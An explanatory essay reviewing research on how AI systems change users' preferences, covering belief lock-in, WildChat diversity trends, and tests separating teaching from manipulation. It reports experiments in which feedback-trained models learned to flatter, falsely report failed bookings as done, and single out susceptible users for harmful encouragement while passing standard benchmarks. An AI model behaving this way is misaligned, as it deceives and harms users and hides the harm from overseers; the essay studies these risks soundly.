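From the ways of behaving that pass, the rule picks one that can't be improved under one set of preferences (θ) without becoming worse under another. It permits some influence, such as teaching that the person would value both before and after being taught. For Bob and Diana it permits only inaction, because the two sets of preferences disagree completely.

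The researchers conclude that all eight rules risk either unwanted influence or excessive caution. They solved five small examples under every rule and marked each result as acceptable, unacceptable or hard to judge. These examples are enough to support the conclusion, because one failure shows that a rule isn't safe everywhere, but they can't show how often a rule would fail in a real product. The constrained rule got no bad marks, but in all five cases it chose inaction, or the ordinary news that a site would show by default. A switched-off assistant would have done just as well, so we can learn little from these examples about what people lose when an AI is cautious. The researchers also assume that the AI knows all of a person's possible preferences and how its actions would change them, which no developer knows.

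People have no formula for helping friends whose preferences change, but they usually do it in ways both sides find acceptable. Carroll and colleagues hope that AI systems could make similar compromises, though developers would still have to decide openly which kinds of influence to allow.

### When one model learns from everybody

Influence may also build up across a population. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues suggest that a language model learns people's views, repeats them back with added authority, and then learns the strengthened views in its next round of training. Over time the variety of views would shrink, and people could become confident in false beliefs.

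Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 users who all estimate the same unknown number. At each step, every user takes a new, imprecise measurement of it. The AI combines the users' beliefs and announces the result, and each user combines the announcement with her own measurements. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and users give the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

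The trouble is that users take the announcement for independent evidence, though it contains their own earlier beliefs. A user whose first measurement was too high hears part of her error back from the AI and counts it as confirmation. Each trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies this recycled confidence by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the factor is 1 or less, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the chance of reaching the truth is zero. With 100 users and weights of 0.05, the factor is 0.25, and the effect of early errors fades. With weights of 0.2, the factor is 4, and the effect of early errors soon outweighs the new measurements.

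Qiu and colleagues note that people give each voice less weight as a group grows, so millions of users may not be enough to pass the threshold. Their model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from other sources. It doesn't fully apply to preferences, because something like a taste for short answers has no true value that people could get wrong. But double counting can still occur in preference data, because a developer may mistake a view that the AI helped to spread for millions of independent opinions.

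The researchers also simulated the loop in text. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played both 100 people, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and an authority they consulted. The authority's only information was what the group believed. On all four topics, opinions started spread out and ended up clustered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9.

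Averaging opinions would have left the group near 0.5, so it can't explain that move. The same language model played everyone, so its bias may have shifted the group to one side. The researchers also told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no outside evidence. The result illustrates how lock-in could happen, but real people have other sources of information and can refuse to listen to an authority.

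### Falling diversity in WildChat

For evidence from real use, Qiu and colleagues turned to WildChat, a public record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a free website over about a year. They had language models list the concepts in each conversation, sorted these into a tree of related topics, and picked out the 2.5% most concerned with morality, politics or religion. They then measured how widely the concepts in users' messages were spread:

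diversity = 1 − log(average of T / t) / log(T)

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and t is the size of the smallest cluster containing both members of a random pair. If the tree has a million concepts and the smallest cluster for every pair has 1,000, diversity is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. If all pairs are unrelated, diversity is 1.

The diversity of these moral and political concepts fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. The website switched to a newer version of one of the models on three dates, and after each switch the trend in diversity bent downwards. This result was fairly consistent across six measures of diversity for two of the switches, but for the third, four of the six measures showed no significant fall.

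The researchers argue that most other influences change gradually, so a sudden change in trend on the day of a switch suggests that the new version caused it. This argument deals well with slow changes, such as a steadily growing audience, but poorly with changes that the switch itself sets off. For example, a better model can attract new visitors or lead existing ones to bring different work.

Suppose the regular visitors write equally often about each of 20 moral topics. After a switch, an equal number of students arrive, all wanting essays on one of those topics, the death penalty. The chance that two random messages are about the same topic rises from 5% to about 29%, although the regulars still write about the same things.

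To account for changes in who used the site, the researchers followed heavy users individually. After updates, diversity fell on all six measures, but the drop was significant on only two. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). A change of audience is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, but the same people may have started using the site for different purposes. For example, someone who used the old version to chat about religion and politics may use the new one to draft a long report on one law.

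The measure is also weak because it counts subjects, not opinions. Two people who argue for and against the death penalty mention much the same concepts, so a debate can look like agreement. The researchers also did not test whether the new versions had learned users' earlier views, the step that would make this a loop. They call their evidence preliminary and recommend randomised experiments, which chatbot companies could do most easily.

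### Models that learn whom to influence

Training experiments give clearer evidence that user feedback can teach a model to exploit people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly had small open models talk with simulated users, then retrained the models on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The models had already been through safety training and at first almost always behaved well.

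Within a few rounds of training, the models learned to do whatever the simulated users rewarded. When users wanted approval for a harmful habit, the models gave it. When a booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about errors, the models claimed that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy conversations susceptible, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Averages hide this behaviour well, because if a model misleads 90% of a susceptible 2% and nobody else, the problem appears in only 1.8% of conversations in a test on typical users. The trained model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before.

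Safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behavior in the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

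Most of these results show a model finding people who already reward bad answers, rather than changing what people want. The closest case to Bob's is a set of conversations in which simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful. The model learned to leave out the risks, more users went ahead, and those who did gave higher ratings. The researchers had programmed the users to enjoy the experience, which they admit is unrealistic. No real people took part in any of the experiments, but OpenAI's experience with the GPT-4o update suggests that real people's ratings can also favour flattery.

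### Preference change in real users

Several recent studies measure the effect of AI on people. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute conversation with one or the other. Only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above a human's. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whatever their original preference. In a further study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to an AI daily for 28 days. Their preferences shifted from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

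Some of this may be ordinary learning, as when someone tries a food she expected to dislike. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a more worrying pattern in randomised trials with 3,534 people, where they varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. Over four weeks, people's wish to keep using the relationship-seeking models no longer matched how much they enjoyed them, and using them had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health. A developer who treated return visits as a sign of quality would have rewarded a model that people wanted to keep using but that did them no measurable good.

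An AI could also get higher ratings by making the alternatives look worse. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports such an effect in its title. If a flattering chatbot makes talking to friends feel like more effort, users may rate the chatbot highly by comparison.

An AI system can influence people without flattery or persuasion. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 Americans advise strangers on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. Others read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to their obligations to others. The differences were small to medium (0.37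 to 0.51 standard deviations) and had nearly vanished by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

Chatbots often ask for a rating right after the conversation, so a temporary shift in a user's preferences could enter the training data as a lasting one. Asking again the next day would show that the shift was temporary.

Personalisation may matter less than repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people sought advice from a model every day for five days. Several of the changes over that time came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation, although personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

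Other evidence suggests that people's broad wishes are fairly steady. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to participants in the PRISM study after about 22 months and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of 530 people, 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words probably made them more likely to agree, though. Someone can also still believe an AI should be honest while coming to prefer answers that flatter her.

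Clear cases of harm also seem rare in individual conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for signs that an AI had distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of them (about one in 2,100) and of distorted actions in 0.018%. It detected no distorted values, but warns that this doesn't mean there were none. A transcript would seldom reveal a slow change like the one in the 28-day study.

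### Telling legitimate change from manipulation

People's preferences often change for good reasons, and some AI systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, exist to help people make such changes. A developer who wants to allow these changes but prevent manipulation could apply several tests.

The *prior consent* test is whether the person agreed to the change beforehand. It protects Bob, who would have refused, and also covers Alice, who asked the assistant to hold her to her diet. But if Alice recovers, or learns that her diet was pointless, the assistant shouldn't hold her to the old request forever. People also can't give informed consent to a taste they have never had. A student who agrees to a music course doesn't yet know what she will hear in the music afterwards.

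*Later endorsement* means judging a change by whether the person is glad of it afterward. This works for Diana, who is grateful for the nudge once she has energy. It fails badly for Bob, because he is also glad once he has been converted. Successful manipulation leaves people glad of the change, so the test is least reliable where the influence was most effective. A developer can improve the test by asking people after they have spent a few weeks without the system, when a passing effect should have faded, but this doesn't help if the change has lasted.

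The *reflection* standard is what the person would think if she were calm, well informed and impartial. Philosophers have long proposed it, and it explains why Diana's case feels different from Bob's, because a well-informed person would probably lose interest in conspiracy theories but might still like exercise. But nobody is fully informed and impartial, so someone has to guess what the person would conclude. If the AI makes the guess, it is again deciding what she ought to want. Her actual choices are an uncertain guide, since the kidney-allocation study found that people can arrive at the same simple rule through either reflection or fatigue.

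Requiring a change to pass all three tests would stop most manipulation, but it would also stop many useful changes. When Diana is tired, she would refuse the nudge, though on a good day she might have told the trainer to ignore her on bad ones. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people express such *meta-preferences*, or preferences about how their own preferences should change. A user could say that she would like to become more patient with difficult books but doesn't want an app to make her check it more often. These statements can also change under influence, so a developer would need to record them early and date them.

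A different approach is to look at how the change came about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative methods and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. Looking at methods can catch a lie that failed, and it doesn't depend on the approval of the person who was deceived. But it would probably not have flagged the conversations in the study of dilemmas, in which the models were instructed not to persuade and people's priorities still changed.

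Developers can at least test whether their system is changing users' preferences. They could give randomly chosen users the new model and leave others on the old one, then ask both groups to judge the same anchor items, and to judge some of those items again after a break. If only the new model's users come to prefer its style, the model has probably changed their taste. Developers still have to judge whether that particular change counts as teaching or manipulation, and they should do so before adding the new votes to the training data.
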